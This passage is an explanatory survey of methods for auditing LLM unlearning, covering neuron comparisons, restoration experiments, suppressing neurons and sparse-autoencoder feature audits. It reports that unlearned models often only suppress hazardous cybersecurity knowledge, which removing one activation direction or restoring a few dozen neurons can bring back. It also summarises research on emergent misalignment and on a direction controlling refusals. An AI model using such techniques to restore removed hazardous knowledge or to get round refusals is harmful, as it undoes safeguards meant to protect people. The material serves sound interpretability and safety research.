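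### What a neuron adds, and when

In Llama and many other current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, a gate and a second factor called "up", as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For neuron $i$,

$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the residual stream as it enters the MLP, and $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's input weights. The neuron then adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $w_i$ is its output vector.

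SiLU barely changes large positive numbers and shrinks strongly negative ones to almost zero. If $g_i \cdot x$ is 4 and $u_i \cdot x$ is 0.5, the activation is about 1.96. If $g_i \cdot x$ is −4 instead, the activation is only about −0.04, so the gate is nearly closed. If $g_i \cdot x$ is 4 and $u_i \cdot x$ is −0.5, the activation is about −1.96, and the neuron subtracts 1.96 times its output vector.

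Suppose that each unit of a neuron's activation raises the logit of "Lisbon", the birthplace of the invented author from the logit lens example, by 1.5. Unlearning could cancel this neuron's contribution in several ways:

| State of the model | Neuron's activation | Effect per unit | Push from other neurons | Total effect on "Lisbon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2 | +1.5 | 0 | +3 |
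| Neuron no longer fires | 0 | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Output vector has changed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other neurons push back | 2 | +1.5 | −3 | 0 |

The output is the same in the last three rows, but only a change to the output vector alters what this neuron can contribute. The auditor therefore has to compare both the weights and the activations on the same text. Activations alone are ambiguous even for a single neuron, because $x$ depends on every earlier layer and the neuron can stop firing when none of its own weights have changed.

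### Restoring one component at a time

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested which of these changes accounts for the effect of unlearning. They treat the MLP as a memory in which each neuron's activation determines how much of its stored output vector is retrieved, so they call the activation a coefficient and the output vector a value vector.

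They worked with LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, and chose ten well-known concepts for each model, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. They unlearned these with gradient difference and with DPO, using text from OLMo's pretraining data and from a public replica of Llama's. They then restored one kind of component to its original state, in five neighbouring layers at a time, and compared the model's logits with those of the original. If $E_u$ is the mean squared difference from the original logits after unlearning and $E_r$ the difference after the restoration, the knowledge recovery score is

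$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{E_r}{E_u}.$$

Cutting the difference from 5 to 1, for instance, gives a score of 0.8. The scores are averages over ten questions per concept and the next 30 tokens of each answer.

| Restored component | Knowledge recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, from layer 15 | above 0.3 |
| Attention outputs, from layer 27 | above 0.4 |
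| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and coefficients | above 0.9 at the peak |

Restoring attention in one layer also changes the input to later MLPs, so part of attention's score could come from the coefficients of those MLPs. When Hong and colleagues held the other components at their unlearned values, attention's score fell to about 0.08 for Llama and 0.2 for OLMo. Restoring the MLP coefficients in the last three layers still gave a score of 0.8 or more.

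The near-zero score for value vectors doesn't prove that they were intact, because restoring a neuron's value vector has no effect if the neuron isn't firing. The coefficient experiment gives better evidence. It passed the original activations through the unlearned model's value vectors and still produced nearly the original logits, so the value vectors in the last layers must have been largely unchanged. It is weaker evidence about the middle layers, where earlier research suggests that MLPs recall facts.

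A score of 0.8 also doesn't show that the unlearned model still contained the facts. The restored coefficients came from the original model and may have supplied the answer, as in Sharma and Trivedi's patching experiment. The result does show that these two methods changed the output mostly by changing how strongly neurons in the last layers fired.

Such a change could easily affect other topics. Hong and colleagues applied DPO, gradient difference and two versions of NPO, and measured how much each model's answers overlapped with its answers before unlearning. As the overlap fell on questions about the target concepts, it also fell on 50 unrelated questions.

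### Concept vectors

A more direct test is to find the value vectors that encode a concept and check whether unlearning changed them. Hong, Yu and colleagues built the ConceptVectors benchmark for this in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (EMNLP 2025, first released in 2024). The benchmark contains hundreds of concepts and the vectors that encode them in two open-weight language models. The restoration study took its twenty concepts from ConceptVectors.

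The unlearning methods that Hong and colleagues tested barely changed the concept vectors and mostly suppressed their use while the model was running. When they disabled the vectors themselves, the model lost the associated knowledge and became less vulnerable to adversarial attacks. This showed that the model relied on the vectors, which could not be concluded just from their resemblance to the concepts.

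Unchanged output vectors are good evidence that a broad concept such as Harry Potter is still in the model, but weaker evidence about a single fact. A neuron whose output vector promotes "Lisbon" does not by itself record who was born there. The link between the author and the city also depends on the input weights that make the neuron fire on the author's name. If unlearning rewrote those weights so thoroughly that nothing in the model connected the two, the fact would be gone even though the vector for Lisbon was unchanged. A retain model, which never learned the fact, would probably have a vector for Lisbon too.

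The restoration experiments covered only DPO and gradient difference. Researchers have since applied neuron-level tools to gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and several newer methods. They used different measures but reached mostly similar conclusions.

### Neurons that learn to suppress an answer

In the last row of the Lisbon table, the neuron that supplied the answer is unchanged, but other neurons counteract it. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) call these other neurons "spurious unlearning neurons" and argue that common unlearning methods create them.

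They measured each neuron's influence on the correct answer $y$ to a question $x$ with an attribution score:

$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's activation, and the derivative is the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation. An activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.05 give a score of 0.1, so the neuron supports the answer. A negative score means the neuron works against it. Yang and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than usual, for any single number inside an attention or MLP block.

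The positive scores should fall if unlearning removed a fact, and the negative scores should grow if it suppressed the fact. Yang and colleagues compared the two changes in models that had unlearned facts about celebrities, which the models had learned in pretraining. For most methods, negative influence grew considerably more than positive influence fell.

These scores are only approximate, because a derivative describes the effect of a very small change and the other neurons may compensate for a larger one. All the scores also shrink as the answer's probability approaches zero, so successful suppression can look like a loss of positive influence. Yang and colleagues still found mainly growth in negative influence, which is more credible because the shrinkage works against that result.

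They also tested the idea by trying to prevent it. Their own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference that discourages negative influence from growing. They then retrained each unlearned model, either on a tenth of the forget set or on 1,000 unrelated instructions, and tested it on forget-set questions that were not in the retraining data:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, part of forget set | Llama 3.2 3B, unrelated text | Qwen 2.5 3B, part of forget set | Qwen 2.5 3B, unrelated text |
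|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 15.3% | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 23.8% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 13.0% |

The most useful comparison is between SSIUU and gradient difference, since they differ only in the penalty. With the penalty, retraining on part of the forget set recovered 14.8% accuracy instead of 48.1% on Llama, and 4.8% instead of 27.8% on Qwen. This supports the claim that the suppressing neurons are one reason forgotten knowledge comes back.

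The individual percentages are less reliable. They seem to come from very small test sets, since 4.76% is 1 in 21 and 68.42% is 13 in 19. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning when accuracy on the forget set reached 0.33, apparently the rate for random guessing, yet they give every model's accuracy before retraining as 0%. They presumably tested only questions that the unlearned model had got wrong. If so, a model that had lost the facts could still get about a third right by guessing after retraining. Many of the figures in the table are below that level, so the results near or above 50% are the clearest signs of recovery.

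### Small networks with readable weights

Nobody knows the complete set of weights that store a fact in a language model. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* by using two-layer networks small enough to read directly.

They trained each network on a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". The network receives the true or false value of every variable and must determine whether at least one clause is fully true. Each clause stands for a concept. After training, some first-layer neurons have large positive weights on the variables of a particular clause and support a "true" output. Others help prevent a wrong "true" output when several variables are true but no clause is complete.

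Kodama and colleagues then erased one clause with each of three methods. The first was gradient ascent. The second, the task vector method, trains a copy of the network to detect the clause better, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original network's weights. The third, distillation, trains a student network to imitate the original on data without that clause. The researchers tuned the methods until the network no longer detected the target clause but still detected the others.

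To see what was left, they computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the clause's weights before and after erasure. They also counted how many rounds of fine-tuning it took before the network again detected at least 80% of the true cases, with a limit of 60 rounds:

| Method | Distance, supporting neurons | Distance, inhibiting neurons | Median rounds, training on the erased clause | Median rounds, training on other clauses |
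|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 | 7 | 37 (54% of runs failed) |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 | 10 | 14 (17% of runs failed) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 | 17 | all runs failed |

After gradient ascent, the network no longer detected the clause, although the pattern of weights that encoded it had barely changed. Fine-tuning on other clauses alone often restored detection. Under both gradient ascent and the task vector, the inhibiting neurons' weights changed more than the supporting neurons' weights, which fits Yang and colleagues' account. But the cosine distances are tiny, and they don't measure changes in the weights' overall size.

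The distillation result is harder to interpret. A distilled network that starts from fresh weights will assign its neurons differently, so its distance from the original would be close to 1 even for clauses it knows well. Its failure to recover the clause after unrelated training is better evidence that the clause was removed. However, it also failed to relearn the clause within 60 rounds when Kodama and colleagues trained it on the whole original dataset, which included examples of the clause. They suggest its new arrangement of weights has little room for another clause, so slow recovery may partly reflect difficulty in learning.

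They also examined why training on other clauses brings an erased one back. To test whether this training moves the weights at random or back along the path that erasure had taken, they measured how much of the movement during recovery lay along the same line as the movement during erasure. For the task vector method, the average share was between 0.91 and 1.00, and gradient ascent gave similar results. Random movement would produce only about 0.42 for a clause with four variables. The weights for clauses that had not been erased moved in the same way, so fine-tuning seems to restore the network's earlier solution as a whole.

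### Reading an output vector with the J-lens

Each neuron's output vector in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, so an auditor needs a way to translate it into words. The logit lens can do this, but it ignores what later layers do with the neuron's contribution.

Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens instead. Its name appears to be short for Jacobian lens, a tool that Neuronpedia, an open-source interpretability platform, credits to Gurnee and colleagues' *Revealing a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. If $J^{(l)}$ describes how a small change in the residual stream at layer $l$ changes it at the end of the network, a lens of this kind would score the words as

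$$W_{\text{out}}\,J^{(l)}\,w_i.$$

If the later layers passed every change along unaltered, $J^{(l)}$ would be the identity matrix and the J-lens would give the same result as the logit lens. In the three-number example, the logit lens missed the year because the output matrix ignored the middle number. If a later layer normally copied that number into one that the matrix uses, the Jacobian would include that step and the J-lens could detect the year. Because the J-lens relies on derivatives, it is most accurate for small changes.

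Shone and Dunlap illustrate the method with a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It activates for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Its activations are negative whenever its gate is open, so it does this by adding the opposite of its output vector. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention the name, and a researcher who knew only those texts could easily conclude that the neuron has no single meaning.

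This was typical of the neurons they examined. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. An auditor can therefore interpret many neurons by what they add, even if the texts that activate them seem unrelated.

### Unlearned models tested on WMDP-cyber

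Shone and Dunlap applied this approach to publicly available models that had unlearned WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They compared each neuron in the unlearned models with the same neuron in the original to find out how each family of methods lowers accuracy and whether the facts are still there. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's article on the research, reports the main figures.

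WMDP-cyber has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, which a model normally answers by choosing A, B, C or D. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing. But a model can fail because it can no longer connect an answer with its letter, so Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

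That is strong evidence against judging unlearning by letter choices, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge the models kept. Correct answers may be easier to recognise for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity, such as more careful wording. Selecting the questions that the original model got right doesn't solve this, because that model may have benefited from the same clues. The size of this effect is hard to estimate without a retain model.

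The lower scores also don't show that the other nine models had lost the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that unlearning lowered the scores in two main ways, and each can hide an answer the model still has.

One group of unlearning methods works like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Here the trigger is cybersecurity text, which disrupts the model's internal computation so that later layers receive little usable information. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test belonged to this group. The same mechanism could explain why an unlearned model may fail an ordinary question when a forget-set question appears next to it.

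Shone and Dunlap examined the disruption as a shift in activations for two of the methods tested, K-FADE and CUT. Cybersecurity questions moved the unlearned models' activations in a common direction. When the researchers removed that one direction, the models ranked the correct answer first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%, according to 新智元. The direction resembles the disruptive one that other researchers had found in RMU.

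A single direction cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the recovered answers must have come from the unlearned models themselves. The starting figures are below half, which suggests these models were among the nine that failed the answer-probability test. If so, the count of 14 underestimates how many of the 23 were suppressing knowledge.

The other mechanism blocks the answer late in the network. It appeared in models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method meant to make safeguards withstand further training. In these models, the correct answer seems to form in the middle layers but is suppressed shortly before the output. A group of neurons that had always been active on all text rose to typically 3 to 50 times their activation before unlearning, and to hundreds of times in some cases with TAR.

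A neuron that fires on all text adds much the same vector whatever the question is. It can push the output towards a few fixed words, and so disrupt the model's choice of answer letter, without erasing the information that distinguishes one answer from another. This would explain why a model might fail the ordinary test and still rank the full answers correctly. The change is also in the late layers, which agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding that unlearning acted mainly through the coefficients of the last layers.

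In several of the models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. This is more informative than restoring all the coefficients in the last layers, because so few neurons have much less capacity to bring in answers from the original model. If they are the ones that fire on all text, they could hardly supply the answer to a specific question. But the restoration recovered only some answers in some models, so it doesn't show that all 23 models had kept their knowledge of cybersecurity.

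### Facts that depend on many neurons

A small change can block a fact that many neurons store together. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap switched off the neurons involved in recalling 18 facts. 新智元 reports that for 15 of these facts, they had to switch off between 44 and 273 neurons before the model lost the fact. The probability of the correct answer fell gradually as they switched off more neurons.

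An auditor who examines only the neuron that contributes most to an answer could wrongly conclude that the model has lost the fact, or that it has kept it. An unlearning method might damage that neuron while dozens of others still supply the answer, or leave it intact but disable enough of the others to make the answer unrecoverable. A better audit would test all the neurons that the original model used for the fact and compare the results with those for a random group of the same size.

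Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved mostly represented concepts related to the fact. After they intervened on the neurons that helped the model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. The remaining neurons probably still supplied the region and the profession. A plausible wrong answer from an unlearned model can therefore mean that it has lost only part of a fact.

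Facts share neurons, so removing one fact can damage others. Disabling the "John" neuron to weaken a model's knowledge of a password-cracking tool could also make it worse at naming the author of a Gospel. An auditor who finds that a method has disabled a group of neurons should test other facts that depend on them, including facts outside the retain set.

Recovery tests also have to cover many facts. If restoring a few neurons brings back the name of one hacking tool, the unlearned model was suppressing that name. But its knowledge of how the tool works could depend on other neurons, which unlearning may have affected differently.

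## Comparing sparse-autoencoder features before and after

Comparing neurons covers what the MLPs add to the residual stream, but attention adds to it too. An auditor can capture both by subtracting one model's residual stream from the other's, but the result is hard to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean difference is a list of 4,096 numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. Many researchers explain this by superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap.

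A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features match something a person can describe, such as Python code. With an SAE, an auditor can turn a list of 4,096 differences into a list of features that became stronger or weaker.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder converts an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations, and the decoder uses that list to build an approximate copy $\hat{h}$. A simple version appears in Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*:

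$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z = \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\|h_n - \hat{h}_n\|^2 + \lambda\|z_n\|_1\right).$$

The left term is the squared reconstruction error. The right term is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so every active feature adds to the loss. Without this penalty, the SAE could combine thousands of meaningless directions for every token. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) gives the usual reason to expect sparse features to make sense: a feature active on only a small fraction of inputs has to capture a meaningful pattern to be useful for reconstruction.

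TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest feature activations for each token and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. This can mislead an auditor. If unlearning makes 30 new features fire strongly, 30 others may be set to zero even though their values before the cutoff haven't changed. Checking those earlier values would reveal this.

The features have no labels after training, so researchers have to add them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, collected the texts that activated each feature most strongly and interpreted them partly by hand and partly with a language model. They also applied the logit lens to each feature's direction to find the words it promotes most.

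Labels made in this way describe a feature's strongest activations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, warned in 2025 that weak activations often don't seem interpretable. They also argued that the usual measure of label quality, an average over randomly chosen features, can hide poorly interpretable features that fire very often. These features can easily reach the top of a list of the features that changed most.

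### The audit step by step

In the simplest audit, the dictionary stays frozen, so a feature has the same direction whichever model's activations the auditor encodes. The procedure is:

1. Take an SAE trained on the original model's activations at some layer.
2. Run the forget set, the retain set and some general text through the original and the unlearned model, and encode both models' activations with the SAE.
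3. For each feature and each kind of text, calculate the firing rate (the share of positions where the feature is active) and the mean strength (its average activation where it is active).
4. Rank the features by how much they changed on the forget set.
5. Repeat the comparison with a control, such as the original model fine-tuned for equally long on harmless text, and discount changes that also appear there.
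6. Read the labels of the features that remain at the top of the list, and check which texts activate them in each model.

Multiplying the firing rate by the mean strength gives a feature's average activation over all positions, which is a convenient number for ranking.

Suppose the forget set consists of questions about an invented novelist born in Lisbon. The auditor records activations at the last token of each question, before the model has read an answer. Otherwise, a feature for Portugal would fire on the word "Lisbon" even in a model that knew nothing about the novelist. These are invented results for four features, with the firing rate followed by the mean strength:

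| Label | Forget set, original | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, control | Retain set, original | Retain set, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in Portugal | 30%, 2.0 | 5%, 0.8 | 29%, 2.0 | 2%, 1.9 | 2%, 1.9 |
| Novelists | 40%, 1.5 | 40%, 1.5 | 41%, 1.5 | 38%, 1.5 | 38%, 1.5 |
| Statements of not knowing | 1%, 1.0 | 35%, 3.0 | 2%, 1.0 | 1%, 1.0 | 3%, 1.2 |
| Places of birth | 20%, 2.5 | 8%, 1.5 | 19%, 2.5 | 18%, 2.5 | 9%, 1.6 |

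The average activation of the Portugal feature on the forget set fell from 0.60 to 0.04. It barely changed in the control or on the retain set, so unlearning probably caused the fall, and the effect was fairly specific to the forget set. The novelist feature did not change, which suggests that the model still represents the type of question. The "statements of not knowing" feature changed most, rising from 0.01 to 1.05, which suggests that the model learned to decline these questions, possibly without losing the facts.

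The drop in the birthplace feature is probably a side effect rather than another success, because the feature fell on the retain set (from 0.45 to 0.14) as well as on the forget set (from 0.50 to 0.12). The auditor should test whether the model can still say where other people were born.

Even the drop in the Portugal feature's activation doesn't prove that unlearning removed the fact, because a feature, like a neuron, can stop firing while the weights that store the fact stay intact.

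### What feature rankings have found

Most evidence for this kind of audit comes from models that gained a behaviour through fine-tuning, not from models meant to lose knowledge. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad material in a narrow area, such as incorrect car-maintenance advice, starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

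They applied an SAE with 2.1 million features to GPT-4o before and after such training, ranked the features by their increase on 44 prompts and kept the top 1,000. They then amplified each one to see whether it caused misaligned answers, which reduced the list to ten. One represented a "toxic persona", and its average increase was enough to distinguish the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study, even with a single prompt.

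In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) added a stricter control. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. A feature that rises only because the training text is about medicine should rise in both copies and cancel out.

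Even with the control, the rankings were hard to interpret. Vetter and colleagues examined the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most, and most had no apparent connection with misalignment. Many responded to particular tokens or to the structure of a prompt or conversation. The size of a feature's change also did not predict how much misalignment it caused when they amplified it. So a ranking gives an auditor candidates to test, and reading only the labels that fit a theory would make the evidence look much more consistent than it is.

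An informal 2024 proposal summarises feature movement in one number, so that auditors can screen many fine-tuned models cheaply. For each token, the auditor lists the $k$ most active features before and after fine-tuning and counts how many appear in both lists. Let $N_s$ be the average count on text about the subject of the fine-tuning and $N_b$ the average on general text. The proposal doesn't spell out the formula for its "intersection difference rate", but the natural reading is

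$$\frac{N_b - N_s}{N_b}.$$

Suppose the two lists of 20 share 16 features on general text but only 12 on cybersecurity text. The rate is then 25%, which would suggest that the fine-tuning concerned cybersecurity.

The researcher tested this on three small chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. In each task, the overlap was more than 15% lower on the fine-tuning subject. This evidence is much too weak to support the researcher's claim of proof that features related to the target change most. The rate was low for Qwen, it fell as $k$ increased, and none of the models had been through unlearning. The measure might help an auditor guess the topic of an unknown forget set, but it can't show what happened to the knowledge because it counts the features that changed without considering which ones they were.

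### Changes outside the dictionary

The main weakness of a frozen dictionary is that it may not fit the unlearned model. The SAE learned directions useful for reconstructing the original model's activations, and unlearning can move activations in directions the original model hardly used.

This can happen in the three-number example from the earlier sections. The original model's activations were $(1, 2, 0)$ for 1948 and $(1, -2, 0)$ for 1949. An SAE could reconstruct both perfectly with three features whose directions are $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, -1, 0)$. The third number was always zero, so learning a direction for it would not have improved the reconstruction.

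Unlearning then adds $(4, 0, 3)$, and the activation for 1948 becomes $(5, 2, 3)$. The closest reconstruction with these features is $(5, 2, 0)$. The auditor would see the first feature rise from 1 to 5, but none of the features would show the shift of 3 in the last number.

More generally, let $e = h - \hat{h}$ be the reconstruction error. The difference between the two models' activations is then

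$$h_u - h_o = \sum_i (z_{u,i} - z_{o,i})\,d_i + (e_u - e_o).$$

Comparing features covers only the sum to the left of the plus sign, so it misses the error. In the example, the error accounts for 9 of the shift's squared length of 25, or 36%.

RMU could cause this problem on a large scale because it pushes activations towards a random target. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with the closest of 65,536 unrelated features, so a few features can reproduce only a little of the shift. The shift is also large, and might activate many features that overlap with it only slightly. Their labels would not help an auditor interpret the shift, because the overlap would be due to chance.

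The auditor should therefore track reconstruction error alongside the features as a warning sign. A rise on the forget set alone shows that unlearning moved those activations away from patterns the SAE can represent, but not whether the knowledge is gone.

### Whether SAEs fit fine-tuned models

Researchers have repeatedly tested whether an SAE trained on one model still works after that model has been fine-tuned. A common measure is the variance explained:

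$$1 - \frac{\sum\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\sum\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 100%, and using the average for every token scores 0%. Another measure is the loss added, which is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

The table combines results from three projects. One 2024 project compared a Mistral model with its chat version. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* covers the mathematics and Python models, and *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) covers Gemma 2.

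| SAE trained on | Fine-tuned version | Variance explained, original | Variance explained, fine-tuned | Loss added, original | Loss added, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat | 68% | 61% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 68% | 58% | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Chat | – | – | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2B (first version) | Chat, then Python | 97% | −1,027% | 0.51 | 4.21 |

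Both Mistral tests show a modest loss of fit. The SAE fails completely on the first Gemma model, where its error is about eleven times the variance it was supposed to explain. About 48% of this SAE's features never fired on the original model, but almost all of them fired on the Python model. An auditor who trusted the feature list would have reported thousands of new features.

The average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' activations was 0.96 for the mathematics model and 0.67 for the Python model. The 2024 project had already found an unusually large difference between the weights of the original and chat versions of this Gemma model.

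The Gemma 2 SAE adds almost the same loss in both models, which suggests that it transfers well, but the added loss is large in both. An added loss of 0.86 means that the model typically gives the correct next token less than half its usual probability ($e^{-0.86} \approx 0.42$), so this SAE misses a lot even in the model it was trained on.

A larger study, *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), covers six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from pretraining text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2–3%, so the text mattered more than the fine-tuning. An auditor who compares the error on WMDP text in the unlearned model with the error on ordinary text in the original could therefore blame unlearning for a difference that the text caused.

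Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire, instead of creating new ones. To test this, they selected the 13–17% of tokens whose activations differed clearly between the two models (cosine similarity below 0.9). On these tokens, the SAE's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the models. In the three-number example, this ratio is 9/25, or 0.36. They also found that only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

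They interpret a ratio below 1 as evidence that the dictionary captures what fine-tuning changed. Such a ratio is reasonable evidence that the old features are still useful, but 0.7 is worrying for an audit, because the part the SAE can't describe is then 70% as large as the change being studied. The ratio is presumably higher on the other tokens, where the models differ less.

A case study of refusals shows how much an SAE dictionary can miss. An approximation of the direction that controls refusals, built from the 64 SAE features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat model, had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction. It could still control refusals, so a partial description can identify the right mechanism.

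### A check before reading any labels

None of these tests used an unlearned model, so an auditor has to measure how well the autoencoder fits each time. The best way is to run the same forget, retain and general text through the original and unlearned models, encode the activations with the autoencoder, and compare the variance explained and the number of features active per token. The original model's results are the baseline, and the control fine-tune's results show how much change to expect from training alone.

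The auditor should then replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure how much the model's predictions change. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) does this with KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. On its example prompts, the divergence was above 7.5 at layer 12, where the model began predicting the wrong words, but as low as 0.01 at layer 24. An auditor could have learned something from the features at layer 24, but not from those at layer 12.

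When this test is run on an unlearned model, replacing the activations with the SAE's output could bring back a blocked answer if the SAE fails to reproduce the noise that blocks it. The SAE would be a poor fit by the usual standard, but the restored answer would also be a sign that the model had only suppressed the fact.

Low reconstruction error is necessary for an SAE to be useful, but doesn't guarantee it. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error on average than those trained on base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text.

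If the fit is poor, the auditor can train the SAE a little further on the unlearned model's activations. In the 2024 Mistral project, 5 million tokens of extra training raised the variance explained in the chat model from 32% to 65%, close to the 69% of an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. (The starting figure was low because it included a few tokens with extremely large activations, which the results in the table exclude.) But further training changes the features, so a feature with the same number may represent different things in the two models. Training one SAE on both models from the start avoids this problem.

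### How stable the features are

Even a dictionary that fits both models is only one of many possible ones. SAE training starts from random weights, and minimizing its loss doesn't guarantee that two runs learn the same features. A feature that seems to explain an unlearning method may have no close match in a second SAE trained on the same data. Auditors can guard against this by repeating the audit with an SAE trained from another random seed and keeping only the results that appear in both.

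The choice of example texts also affects which features are selected. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that are more active on cybersecurity text than on general text. They studied a diffusion language model, which writes by gradually filling in masked words. When they repeated the selection with resampled texts, the overlap between two selections (features in both, divided by features in either) was only 0.49 to 0.54. If the two lists are the same length, about a third of the features in each are missing from the other. An auditor should also resample the texts and trust the features that recur.

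Features can also split. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature, such as "places in Portugal", with several narrower ones, such as "Lisbon" and "Porto". A drop that would be obvious in the broad feature may then be spread across many small changes, each ranked too low to notice.

Feature absorption is harder to detect. The SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by building the general idea of Portugal into the "Lisbon" feature. The "places in Portugal" feature then fires for Porto but not for Lisbon, although its label doesn't mention the exception. If unlearning weakened the "Lisbon" feature, the Portugal feature could start firing for Lisbon to represent what was left, and the auditor would mistake this for an increase in the model's knowledge of Portugal. Comparing groups of features with similar directions is safer than comparing single features.

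Hatua and colleagues studied how the size of the dictionary affects the separation between forgotten and retained material. They fine-tuned four small models on TOFU and trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 features on every layer. For each of 19 authors, they found the features that were most specific to that author and weakened them while the model was running. The table shows how much this raised the model's loss on the forgotten author, divided by how much it raised the loss on the authors to retain:

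| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small (117M) | GPT-2 Medium (345M) | GPT-2 Large (774M) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

With a 4K dictionary, weakening the selected features in GPT-2 Large damaged the model's knowledge of the other authors almost as much as its knowledge of the forgotten one. A larger dictionary helped a lot in the two largest models but not in the smallest. An audit of a larger model with too small a dictionary could therefore blame an unlearning method for side effects that come from features mixing several authors. The best layer varied across models with no clear pattern, so the auditor has to test several.

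Hatua and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries help by separating the features for forget and retain text. As the dictionary grew, the share of active features that both kinds of text activated fell from 94% to 33% in Llama but stayed at about 96% in GPT-2 Small. This separation can't fully explain the trend, because Llama's share was already 34% at a dictionary size of 16K and hardly changed after that, while the ratio in the table rose from 4.35 to 6.06. All four models are tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue in larger ones.

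### SAEs against simpler tools

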